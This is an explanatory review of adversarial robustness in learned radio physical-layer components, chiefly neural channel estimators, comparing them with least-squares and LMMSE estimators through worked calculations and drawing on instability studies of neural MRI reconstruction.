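# Adversarial robustness of learned channel estimators and other physical-layer components

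## The learned parts of a radio receiver and how their errors are scored

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when someone chooses its input to make it fail. A radio receiver's input is the signal at its antenna, and anyone with a transmitter in range can add to that signal. Robustness has become a practical concern because engineers are replacing parts of the physical layer, which turns bits into radio signals and back, with neural networks. They usually train and test these networks on simulated channels with random noise and report the average error. That average is a much better measure of ordinary operation than of how the network handles a small signal an attacker has designed to make it fail.

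### One slot, from bits to radio and back

Most current cellular and Wi-Fi systems use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which spreads data over many narrow subcarriers. When a phone sends data to a base station, it first adds redundancy with an error-correcting code so that the base station can correct errors. It then maps groups of coded bits to complex numbers whose amplitude and phase carry the bits. A common mapping, 16-QAM, packs four bits into each number. These numbers fill a grid with subcarriers along one axis and time along the other. In some grid cells, the phone replaces data with pilots, which are symbols whose values the base station already has. An inverse Fourier transform turns each time column into a waveform, and the phone copies the end of each waveform to its front so that echoes of one column do not spill into the next.

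*When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (Elnashar, 2026) benchmarks 5G uplink reception using a slot, a grid of 312 subcarriers by 14 time columns, or 4,368 cells. The transmitter expands 10,504 data bits into 16,224 coded bits, which fill 4,056 cells at four bits per cell. The remaining 312 cells, about 7% of the grid, are for pilots.

On the way to the base station the signal reflects off walls and ground and arrives as several overlapping copies. Their combined effect is the channel, a change in strength and phase that differs from subcarrier to subcarrier. On subcarrier $k$ the base station receives $y_k = H_k x_k + w_k$, where $x_k$ is the transmitted value, $H_k$ the channel and $w_k$ noise. A handful of echoes determines all the $H_k$, so engineers usually write the channel as a short vector $\mathbf{h}$ of echo strengths and phases and collect the received pilots into one equation:

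$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{w}.$$

The receiver can compute $\mathbf{B}$ in advance because $\mathbf{B}$ contains only the pilot values and the phase rotation that each echo delay causes. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a base station with many antennas, each sending pilots on its own subcarriers.

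The receiver estimates $\mathbf{h}$ from $\mathbf{y}$ and works out the channel on the data cells. It then equalises the signal, undoing the channel's change of strength and phase. Next it demaps the signal by computing a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for every coded bit. The sign of the LLR is the guess (0 or 1) and its size is the confidence. The decoder takes the LLRs, uses the code's redundancy to correct errors, and runs a checksum on the result. An error in the channel estimate carries through all the later steps.

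### Classical and neural channel estimators

The least-squares estimator picks the channel that best reproduces the received pilots:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{LS}} = (\mathbf{B}^H\mathbf{B})^{-1}\mathbf{B}^H\mathbf{y},$$

where $^H$ denotes the conjugate transpose. With one pilot per unknown this amounts to dividing the received value by the pilot, as Mei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis on Machine Learning-Based Channel Estimation*, note. It needs no knowledge of the channel or the noise, and the price is that the noise goes straight into the estimate.

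The linear minimum mean-square error (LMMSE) estimator adds statistics: the channel's mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, its covariance $\mathbf{R}$ (how strong each coefficient usually is, and which coefficients vary together) and the noise variance $\sigma^2$. It computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{LMMSE}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{K}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{B}\boldsymbol{\mu}), \qquad \mathbf{K} = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{B}^H(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{R}\mathbf{B}^H + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}.$$

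The linear minimum mean squared error (LMMSE) estimator has the lowest average squared error of any linear estimator for the channel and noise statistics it is designed for. Suppose four antennas have exactly the same channel, with an average energy of 1 on each, and the noise variance is 0.1. Least squares treats the antennas separately, and its total squared error is 0.4 on average. LMMSE in effect averages the four readings, which reduces the error to about 0.1. It multiplies the received pilots by a matrix $\mathbf{K}$ that doesn't depend on the received signal, so an extra disturbance $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ on the pilots always moves the estimate by $\mathbf{K}\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

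The best estimator, linear or not, is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}\mid\mathbf{y}]$. When channel and noise are both Gaussian, the conditional mean and LMMSE coincide, and a neural network can at best match an LMMSE filter that has the right statistics. Many channels are not Gaussian. Mei and colleagues describe one whose covariance depends on the angles of the propagation paths, which change from user to user. If the receiver had the angles, the LMMSE filter for those angles would be optimal. Without them, the optimal estimator is a weighted mixture of the filters for all possible angles. The weights depend on the received pilots, so the estimator is nonlinear, and its exact expression is hard to derive.

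A neural estimator learns an approximation to this function from examples. Engineers generate many pairs of a noisy least-squares estimate and the true channel, and adjust the network's weights to minimise the average squared error over the pairs. This requires neither $\mathbf{R}$ nor a formula for the conditional mean. *Deep Learning for MIMO Channel Estimation* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2019) shows that a network of this kind approaches the conditional mean as the training set grows. The argument uses the fact that a network with rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input, divides the space of received signals into regions and applies a separate linear formula, $\mathbf{W}_k\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_k$, in each, whereas LMMSE uses one formula everywhere. This accounts for the gain on complicated channels, but it also means that no single matrix describes how a disturbance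 changes the estimate.

A conventional receiver interpolates the channel between pilots, usually on simple assumptions about how smoothly the channel varies. Lin (2026) argues in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* that a network may recover the channel from fewer pilots by exploiting correlations over time, frequency and antennas, which would free cells for data. The receiver would then rely less on measurement and more on what the network learned in training. Hu and colleagues found that learned estimators degrade significantly when the statistics of the training data do not match those where the estimator is used. LMMSE has a similar weakness because it depends on the right covariance.

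### The other learned components

A neural receiver replaces channel estimation, equalisation and demapping together: the received grid goes in and LLRs come out. The best-known design, DeepRx, is a convolutional network, and its developers reported gains of 0.5 to 2 dB over a well-tuned conventional receiver. (The decibel, dB, is explained below.)

Channel-state feedback is needed when uplink and downlink use different frequencies, because the base station cannot measure the downlink channel. The phone estimates the channel and reports back, but with a large antenna array this report becomes long. In a learned scheme, an encoder network in the phone compresses the channel estimate into a few numbers and rounds them to bits. A decoder network in the base station reconstructs the channel state information (CSI), which the base station uses to aim its transmission.

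*FM-Receiver* (2026) lists error-correction decoding, beam management and positioning among the other physical-layer tasks to which engineers have applied AI. A learned decoder takes LLRs and outputs data bits, often by adding trained weights to the message-passing steps of a classical decoder. An end-to-end autoencoder trains the transmitter and receiver as one network, so the signal it learns need not resemble any standard modulation. A modulation classifier identifies the modulation used in a stretch of received signal, without recovering the data, which is useful for monitoring spectrum.

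### Decibels, NMSE, BLER and PSR

Radio engineers express energy ratios in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, one tenth is −10 dB and one hundredth is −20 dB. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a signal 20 dB below another has a tenth of its amplitude.

The standard score for a channel estimate is the normalised mean-square error,

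$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}\right],$$

which divides the squared error by the channel's own energy. Lower is better. An estimator that always answers "zero" scores exactly 0 dB, so a positive NMSE in decibels means that the receiver would have done better to ignore the estimate.

If the channel in the four-antenna example has energy 1 on each antenna, its total energy is 4. The least-squares error of 0.4 is a tenth of that, so its NMSE is −10 dB. The NMSE of LMMSE is about −16 dB. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the attacker's energy relative to the legitimate signal's. If an attacker's signal arrives during the pilots with a total energy of 0.04, against 4 for the pilots, the PSR is −20 dB.

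That figure is measured at the receiver. Zhai and colleagues instead define PSR by the energy each side transmits. If the attacker sends at −4 dB, roughly 40% of the base station's energy, and the path from attacker to phone is 16 dB weaker than the path from the base station, the disturbance reaches the phone at −20 dB. The same attack is therefore −4 dB under one convention and −20 dB under the other, so published budgets mean little unless the paper states where they were measured.

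Neural receivers and decoders produce bits, so their usual score is the block error rate (BLER) or frame error rate (FER), the share of coded blocks or frames decoded wrongly. Cellular links can tolerate a 10% BLER because the receiver asks for a retransmission when a block fails, so engineers often compare receivers by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) each needs to reach that rate. A "1 dB gain" means that the better receiver reaches 10% BLER with about 21% less signal power. Elnashar simulated 200 slots at each SNR and puts the standard error of the resulting figure at about 0.3 dB, so differences of a few tenths of a decibel can be due to chance.

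BLER does not rise in proportion to NMSE. An error-correcting code tolerates moderate channel errors and then fails over a narrow range, so an NMSE increase of a few decibels can leave BLER almost unchanged in one setting and cause most blocks to fail in another.

### Benign and adversarial error

Write $f$ for any estimator. Its benign error is the average over channels and random noise:

$$E_{\mathrm{benign}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{w}}\left[\frac{\|f(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{w})-\mathbf{h}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}\right].$$

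The average depends on which channels are included. Elnashar tested a public DeepRx model with 1.23 million parameters in 16 scenarios, none involving an attacker. The model beat a practical conventional receiver by 1 to 2 dB in three scenarios and tied in ten. It was about 2 dB worse in another, which used a simpler modulation, and could not process the modulation in a fifteenth. The last scenario used a pilot layout that 5G permits but the training data lacked, and there the model's output looked normal but the bits were badly wrong. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a related problem in CSI feedback, where switching from one simulator's channels to another's is enough to require retraining.

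Adversarial error keeps the average over channels and noise but puts a maximum inside it:

$$E_{\mathrm{adv}}(f;\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{w}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-\mathbf{h}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}\right].$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the energy that PSR measures. For each channel and noise sample, the attacker picks the $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that causes the largest error. Since $\boldsymbol{\delta}=0$ is always allowed, adversarial error is never lower than benign error. For receivers that output bits, replacing the fraction inside the brackets with 1 if the block fails and 0 otherwise gives an adversarial BLER.

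The position of the maximum matters. Inside the average, the attacker gets to see the current channel and noise before choosing, which few real attackers could do. If the maximum moves outside, the attacker must commit to one $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for all channels:

$$\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{w}}\left[\frac{\|f(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{w}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-\mathbf{h}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}\right] \le E_{\mathrm{adv}}(f;\varepsilon).$$

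The single perturbation that solves this problem is called a universal perturbation. In theory it does less damage than a perturbation computed separately for each input, but it is much closer to something an attacker could transmit.

Researchers cannot compute these maxima exactly for neural networks of realistic size, so they search for them. The fast gradient method (FGM) computes the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the error with respect to the received signal, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ along it: $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{g}/\|\mathbf{g}\|$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and shrinks the perturbation back to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it exceeds that length. PGD usually finds more harmful perturbations, because the direction of fastest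 growth can change a short distance from the starting point. To build a universal perturbation, researchers run the same kind of search on the average error over a large sample of channels. Zhai and colleagues also train a generator network for this purpose, which learns from channel statistics and does not need to observe the current channel when it transmits.

FGM and PGD are white-box attacks in their basic form, because computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the network. Both give only a lower bound on the true maximum, so if a search finds no harmful perturbation, the network may be robust or the search may have been weak. Comparing the perturbation with random noise of the same energy, as a control, shows how much of the harm comes from the attacker's design rather than from added interference in general.

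### Standards and products in late 2026

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the consortium that writes the cellular standards, first studied AI for the 5G radio link in CSI feedback, beam management (choosing the direction in which an antenna array transmits) and positioning. Release 19 of the 5G standard already contains signalling for AI-based beam management, positioning and CSI prediction, according to Lin of the chip maker Nvidia. Compressed CSI feedback took longer because it needs a matching encoder and decoder, often from two different manufacturers. 3GPP approved full specification work on it in June 2025, as part of Release 20, according to IEEE 802.11 (2025), the Wi-Fi standards working group, which follows 3GPP's work. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later companies were still running trials to find out whether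 one vendor's encoder works with another's decoder.

3GPP specifies supporting functions such as data collection, model delivery, performance monitoring and the operator's means of control, but not the neural networks themselves. Channel estimators and neural receivers mostly fall outside even these specifications. Lin points out that if a phone uses a neural network for channel estimation, equalisation or demapping but receives the same pilots as any other phone, the base station cannot detect the difference. The choice of network is then up to the manufacturer, like the choice of the algorithm it replaces.

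This would change if 6G let a base station send fewer pilots to phones with a capable receiver. A draft list of study topics in 3GPP's radio working group includes this and CSI compression, but only as proposals. Lin describes a progression from sparser pilot grids, to pilots superimposed on data, to transmission with no explicit pilots, and regards the last as longer-term research.

The 6G timetable leaves time for such changes. The study of the radio interface runs until June 2027, and the specification work runs from March 2027 to December 2028. Ngo and colleagues expect commercial launch around 2030. The signal model above should still apply, since 6G keeps the same form of OFDM as its baseline. Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* (2026) describes 6G as building directly on 5G, with targeted enhancements.

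AI has reached products faster than standards, though mostly in functions other than channel estimation. *Ericsson AI in RAN* (de Looper, 2026) reports that Ericsson has put AI models into its existing radios and baseband units, with throughput gains of up to 15% in trials with T-Mobile. By September the company had around 15 customers in live deployments or trials, according to *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026). *Nokia restates AI-RAN target* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Nokia puts its current gain in spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, at a little above 20% over a traditional solution and is aiming for 100% by 2028. The Australian operator Optus attributes gains on its live network to link adaptation (matching the modulation and code rate to the channel), coverage prediction and compensation, according to *AI-RAN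 gets real* (Blackman, 2026). None of these is channel estimation. An overall throughput figure does not identify the function that produced the gain, and a neural channel estimator in a commercial receiver would not show up in the signals that the standard defines.

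## Why a small average error does not bound the worst case

The largest possible gap between an estimator's adversarial and benign errors depends on how strongly its output responds to different small changes in its input. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, describes this response.

### Random noise and aimed noise

Take an estimator $f$ that receives $n$ pilot values. Its Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ at an input $\mathbf{y}$ lists how fast each output changes with each input, so a small disturbance $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ moves the estimate by about $\mathbf{J}\boldsymbol{\delta}$:

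$$f(\mathbf{y}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx f(\mathbf{y}) + \mathbf{J}\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

This is exact for LMMSE, where $\mathbf{J}$ is the fixed matrix $\mathbf{K}$, and approximate for a neural network, where $\mathbf{J}$ varies with the input.

Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular outputs, scaling the part of the input along direction $i$ by a singular value $g_i$. The largest singular value, $g_1$, is the local gain, the most by which the estimator can magnify a small change at that input.

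Random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension has the same average energy, $\sigma^2$, along every direction. The energy it adds to the output is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{J}\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \sigma^2\,(g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_n^2).$$

An attacker with energy $\varepsilon^2$ can put all of it along the first direction, which adds $\varepsilon^2 g_1^2$. If the attacker has the same total energy as the noise, $\varepsilon^2 = n\sigma^2$, the attacker's effect exceeds that of the noise by the factor

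$$\frac{n\,g_1^2}{\sum_i g_i^2} = \frac{n}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i g_i^2}{g_1^2}.$$

The number $r$ is the stable rank of $\mathbf{J}$, roughly the number of directions to which the estimator responds strongly. If the estimator passes every direction equally, $r$ equals $n$ and the attacker gains nothing by aiming. The LMMSE estimator for the four identical antennas described earlier has $r = 1$. It averages the four readings, so only a disturbance common to all of them moves the estimate, and an attacker who sends the same value to every antenna adds four times as much error energy as random noise does. Good estimators tend to have a small $r$ because they achieve low benign error by rejecting noise in directions the channel never occupies.

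Benign error does limit the gain, but loosely. It includes the noise that passes through the estimator as well as any error the estimator would make without noise. For a channel of energy 1, $\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$ is therefore at most about $E_{\mathrm{benign}}$, averaged over inputs. Since $g_1^2$ is one term of the sum,

$$g_1^2 \lesssim \frac{E_{\mathrm{benign}}}{\sigma^2}.$$

A perturbation with the same energy as the noise can then add an error of up to $n$ times the benign error, where $n$ is the number of pilots. With 120 pilots, the factor is 120, or 21 dB.

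A given benign error limits the worst case less tightly when the noise is weaker. Suppose engineers train and test a network on 120 pilots with a total noise energy of 0.01, 20 dB below the signal, and its benign error is also 0.01 (−20 dB). Now suppose a fault multiplies the amplitude of any input by 5 along one direction in which the channel never lies. The noise along that direction has energy 0.01/120, so the fault adds 25 × 0.01/120, or about 0.002, to the error. The benign error rises to 0.012 (−19.2 dB), a loss of 0.8 dB that is easy to miss. An attacker who sends energy 0.01 along the same direction adds 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, which raises the error to about −6 dB.

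A test set would almost never contain such an input. The attacker's signal lies along one direction and is $\sqrt{120}$, or about 11, standard deviations of the noise. Gaussian noise goes that far in that direction less than once in $10^{27}$ draws. If the training data had no noise at all, the fault would not affect the training error, and nothing in training would remove it.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, use the same quantities to argue that training on noisy channels makes a network robust. For a learned decoder that reconstructs images directly from received radio symbols, they show that the benign error is at most $n\sigma^2G^2$, where $G$ is the largest gain at any input, and infer that a low benign error requires a small $G$. The inequality means that a small $G$ guarantees a low benign error, but a network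 can also reach a low benign error with one large gain and many small ones. A low benign error implies only the limit above, which is $n$ times looser and covers only the inputs that the average includes. This flaw in the explanation does not affect their measurements of how much power an attack on the decoder needs.

### A worked example

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, analyse a model simple enough to work through by hand. In radio terms, a receiver sees a channel on 120 pilot tones. The channel has few echoes, so its values across the tones always lie in a 12-dimensional subspace, which the receiver knows. The channel and the noise each have a total energy of 1. The noise spreads evenly over all 120 dimensions, so only 0.1 of its energy lies in the subspace. The attacker's perturbation also has energy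 0.1, which is a PSR of −10 dB at the receiver.

The LMMSE estimator for this model has two steps. It projects the received signal onto the subspace, which discards nine tenths of the noise, and then shrinks the result by

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+0.1} = 0.909.$$

Channel and noise are both Gaussian here, so no other estimator, linear or not, has a lower benign error.

**Benign error.** Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the channel and $\mathbf{z}$ the noise inside the subspace. The estimate is $\alpha(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{z})$, and its error is

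$$\mathbf{v} = \alpha(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{z}) - \mathbf{c} = -(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{c} + \alpha\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The two parts are independent, so their energies add: $0.091^2 \times 1 + 0.909^2 \times 0.1 = 0.008 + 0.083 = 0.091$, or −10.4 dB.

A random perturbation of energy 0.1 spreads over 120 dimensions, so only 0.01 of that energy falls inside the subspace. After shrinking, this part adds $0.909^2 \times 0.01 = 0.008$ to the error, bringing the total to 0.099, or −10.0 dB.

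**Worst perturbation.** The attacker puts all the energy inside the subspace. The perturbation has length $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.316$ and moves the estimate by $0.909 \times 0.316 = 0.287$. The energy of the new error is

$$\|\mathbf{v}+\alpha\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{v}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\alpha\boldsymbol{\delta} + \alpha^2\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2.$$

The middle term, the cross term, is largest when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ points in the direction of the error that the estimator already makes. That error has a typical length of $\sqrt{0.091} = 0.302$, so the cross term is $2 \times 0.302 \times 0.287 = 0.173$. The total is $0.091 + 0.173 + 0.083 = 0.347$, or −4.6 dB. (The length of $\mathbf{v}$ varies a little between draws. Averaging over this gives 0.343, which is still −4.6 dB.)

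The last term, 0.083, is ten times what the random perturbation added. This ratio is $n/r$, since the estimator responds equally to 12 of 120 directions. The cross term is about twice as large as the last term. It averages to zero for a random perturbation, which is as likely to reduce the existing error as to increase it.

An attacker would have to know the receiver's noise in advance to exploit the cross term fully. A fixed perturbation inside the subspace does not require this knowledge. Its cross term averages to zero, so the average error is $0.091 + 0.083 = 0.174$, or −7.6 dB. The table compares LMMSE with least squares applied to each tone separately, which does not use the subspace.

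| Perturbation of energy 0.1 | LMMSE | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 (−10.4 dB) | 1.00 (0.0 dB) |
| Random | 0.099 (−10.0 dB) | 1.10 (0.4 dB) |
| Fixed, inside the subspace | 0.174 (−7.6 dB) | 1.10 (0.4 dB) |
| Worst for each input | 0.347 (−4.6 dB) | 1.73 (2.4 dB) |

The gap between benign and worst-case error is 2.4 dB for least squares and 5.8 dB for LMMSE, yet LMMSE's error is 7 dB lower under the worst attack. A wide gap can therefore result from a very low benign error, and does not by itself show that an estimator is poor.

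Zhang and colleagues derive a general version of this calculation. If an estimator's gain never exceeds $G$, then

$$E_{\mathrm{adv}} \le \left(\sqrt{E_{\mathrm{benign}}} + G\,\varepsilon\right)^2,$$

and the LMMSE estimator essentially reaches this limit, with $G = \alpha$. Bounding the worst case in this way requires both the benign error and the gain, and the usual tests measure only the benign error.

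The estimator with the 5.8 dB gap is optimal for its statistics and has no learned parts. A perfectly trained network would compute the same function and have the same gap, so learning accounts only for any additional gap in a real network. The 5.8 dB gap is not a minimum, because an estimator that shrinks its estimates more can lower the worst-case error by giving up some benign accuracy.

### What a network adds

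Engineers can compute the gain of a linear estimator before they deploy it, and it is the same for every input. Del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, give the formula for least squares with a penalty on the energy of the solution, which is closely related to LMMSE:

$$G = \max_m \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_m}}{\sigma_m + 2\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and the $\sigma_m$ measure how strongly the measurements capture each direction of the unknown signal. Whatever the $\sigma_m$ are, $G$ cannot exceed $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda})$. A strong penalty keeps the gain low but increases bias, while a weak one can allow a large gain. With $2\lambda = 0.01$ the limit is 5, as large as the gain of the faulty network above. Classical estimators can therefore be sensitive too, but their designers can calculate the sensitivity in advance.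 The guarantee is weaker for some nonlinear classical methods. For penalties between the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares, del Aguila Pla and colleagues prove only that the gain is bounded within any limited set of measurements.

A typical neural network has no useful bound of this kind. A network with rectified linear units applies a separate matrix in each region of its input space, so its gain varies between regions. Training adjusts these matrices to reduce the average error on the training data, so regions with more training examples have more influence on the result. In a region with no examples, the gain depends on how the layers happen to extend what they learned elsewhere. A perturbation can also push an input from a well-trained region into a neighbouring one, so the harm can exceed what the Jacobian at the starting point predicts.

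A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set misses the regions where the error is large, because its examples fall where the training examples did. Enlarging the test set gives a more precise estimate of the average error over that distribution.

Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, measured how the gain varies in AUTOMAP, a network that turns raw magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measurements directly into an image. They trained it on 50,000 brain images, then added a little Gaussian noise to each test input and divided the change in the output by the change in the input. This ratio tended to rise with the reconstruction error (rank correlation 0.85). They also compared 5,000 new brain images with 5,000 knee images, a kind the network had not seen in training. Using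 the ratio alone, they could distinguish a randomly chosen knee image from a randomly chosen brain image about 88% of the time.

Because the noise was random, the ratio estimates the typical gain over all directions, $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2/n}$, which is smaller than the largest gain by a factor of $\sqrt{n/r}$. AUTOMAP had 32,768 inputs and 16,384 outputs in this experiment, so $r$ is at most 16,384 and the largest gain is at least 1.4 times the estimate. If the network responds strongly to only a few hundred directions, the factor is about 10.

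### The precedent in medical imaging

An MRI scanner measures some of an image's spatial frequencies, and software reconstructs the image from them. Channel estimation is mathematically similar. In both problems, an unknown signal passes through a known matrix and picks up noise, and prior knowledge is used to fill in what the measurements miss. Researchers replaced classical MRI reconstruction methods with neural networks and judged the networks by average image quality, much as radio engineers now judge learned estimators by NMSE.

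In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six such networks. AUTOMAP, DAGAN, Deep MRI and MRI-VN were for MRI. Ell 50 and Med 50 share one design for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray projections. Ell 50 was trained on pictures of ellipses and Med 50 on medical scans. The MRI networks used between 15% and 60% of a full set of measurements, and the CT networks used 50 projection angles.

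The first of three tests searched for small harmful perturbations. For an image $\mathbf{x}$ with measurements $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}$, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, describe a search for the change $\mathbf{r}$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{A}\mathbf{r}) - f(\mathbf{y})\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\mathbf{r}\|^2.$$

The first term of the objective rewards a large change in the reconstruction, and the second penalises a large perturbation. The attack followed the gradient uphill in many small steps, and stopping it early gave weaker versions. The runs on Deep MRI stopped after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps, and those on AUTOMAP after as few as 12.

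The smallest perturbation to Deep MRI was invisible, yet it produced a false structure that a doctor could mistake for a real one. The perturbations to AUTOMAP looked like white noise. The researchers had drawn a small heart on the brain image to track the damage, and it faded from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew, until it disappeared. MRI-VN also produced misleading artefacts, and Med 50 was moderately unstable. A classical method given the same perturbed data showed no comparable damage. For Deep MRI, the artefact remained after the researchers added random noise with a quarter of the perturbation's length, so an attacker would not need to find one exact perturbation.

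The second test added small but clearly visible details, such as letters and card symbols, and checked whether they survived. Ell 50 erased them and DAGAN blurred them, while Deep MRI reproduced them well although its training data contained no such shapes. Stability in one test did not predict stability in the other. The third test gave the networks extra measurements. Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN got worse, MRI-VN stayed about the same, and only Deep MRI improved. The radio equivalent would be a learned estimator that becomes less accurate when the base station sends more pilots.

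The study gives limited evidence about the size of the gap. The main text describes the perturbations as "almost invisible" but doesn't report their energy relative to the measurements (the PSR). The search also penalised size without fixing a budget, so the six networks faced perturbations of different strengths. Finally, the researchers designed each perturbation against the network and then reused it on the classical method. According to later work, a perturbation designed against the classical method can hurt it about as much as one designed against the network hurts the network.

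In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) fixed these problems by training more than 25 networks, setting a budget relative to the length of the measurements, and attacking the networks and a classical method separately. Their networks did not show severe instability. In simulated MRI, perturbations of up to 3% of the measurements' length (a PSR of about −30 dB) caused almost imperceptible errors. At larger budgets the networks reconstructed false ellipses, but the classical method reconstructed the same ellipses from the same data, because the attack had in effect added real ellipses to the measurements. The same happens in the worked example, where the worst perturbation lies inside the channel's subspace and looks like a channel to any estimator.

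Genzel and colleagues also produced the instability on purpose. They trained two copies of a network to reconstruct handwritten digits, one on noisy measurements and one on noise-free measurements. The noise-free copy's error became very large at an adversarial perturbation of about 15% (−16.5 dB), while the other copy remained stable. This agrees with the limit $E_{\mathrm{benign}}/\sigma^2$, which disappears when training has no noise. Genzel and colleagues suggest that noise-free training may also explain the results of Antun and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was trained with white noise on its measurements. However, noise that is too weak would also leave the gain poorly constrained.

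Researchers also disagree about whether such failures could happen by chance. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, argue that they are not rare, and trace them to parts of the image that the measurements barely capture. They gave Deep MRI 100 random noise vectors and kept the one that caused the largest artefact. The reconstruction contained a false dark area, as it did when they repeated the test with 20 vectors and with only one. If one random draw is enough, ordinary noise is harmful and a test with noise at that level would include the failure, although averaging the error over the whole image could hide a small dark patch. The aimed perturbations in the calculation above are different, since random noise essentially never produces them.

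Newer networks can still be very sensitive. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, attacked two widely used designs, U-Net and VarNet, on the public fastMRI scans. They searched for a perturbation that would make the network draw a short white line that was not in the scan. On brain scans, the perturbation changed a plain, unlearned reconstruction by about 1% (root-mean-square). It changed U-Net's output by 76% on average, with a wide spread between scans, and VarNet's by 10%. Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such errors, but they report no test with random noise of the same size, and a perturbation that took 150 search steps to find is weak evidence about noise. They also note that researchers have not yet agreed on whether classical methods are more stable than neural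 networks.

Across the earlier imaging studies, Krainovic and colleagues find that the squared error caused by an attack is mostly proportional to the energy of the perturbation, as expected from the Jacobian, with a constant that may be large. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) trains linear and neural reconstructions to minimise the worst-case error over a set of allowed perturbations, and derives explicit upper bounds on that error.

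Proportional growth in error is a property of outputs that vary smoothly, such as an image or a channel estimate. A component that makes a decision, such as a modulation classifier, can switch its answer after a tiny change if the input is near the boundary between two answers. Genzel and colleagues tested this by passing reconstructed digits to a network that classified them. Under attack, the digits remained recognisable to a person but the classifier gave the wrong answer, with both the classical and the neural reconstructions.

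## How much benign accuracy robustness costs in theory

For a channel in a known subspace, as in the worked example, Krainovic and colleagues calculated how much an estimator should shrink its estimates to perform best under attack, and how much benign accuracy it loses by doing so. The loss is small in this case because the pilots measure every part of the channel equally well. It can be much larger when there are too few pilots to determine the channel.

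### The best linear estimator under attack

Let $S$ be the energy of the channel, $N$ the energy of the noise that falls inside the subspace, and $\varepsilon^2$ the energy of the perturbation. In the worked example $S = 1$, $N = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$. Krainovic and colleagues prove that, for $\varepsilon^2 < S$, the linear estimator with the lowest worst-case error projects the received signal onto the subspace and multiplies it by

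$$\alpha = \frac{1}{S+N}\left(S - \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{SN}{S+N-\varepsilon^2}}\right).$$

LMMSE also projects and shrinks, with $\alpha = S/(S+N)$, so the second term in the brackets is the extra shrinkage that is optimal under attack. If $\varepsilon^2 \ge S$, the attacker has enough energy to cancel the channel, and the best estimator always outputs zero. The theorem covers estimators with a symmetric matrix and becomes exact as the subspace dimension goes to infinity.

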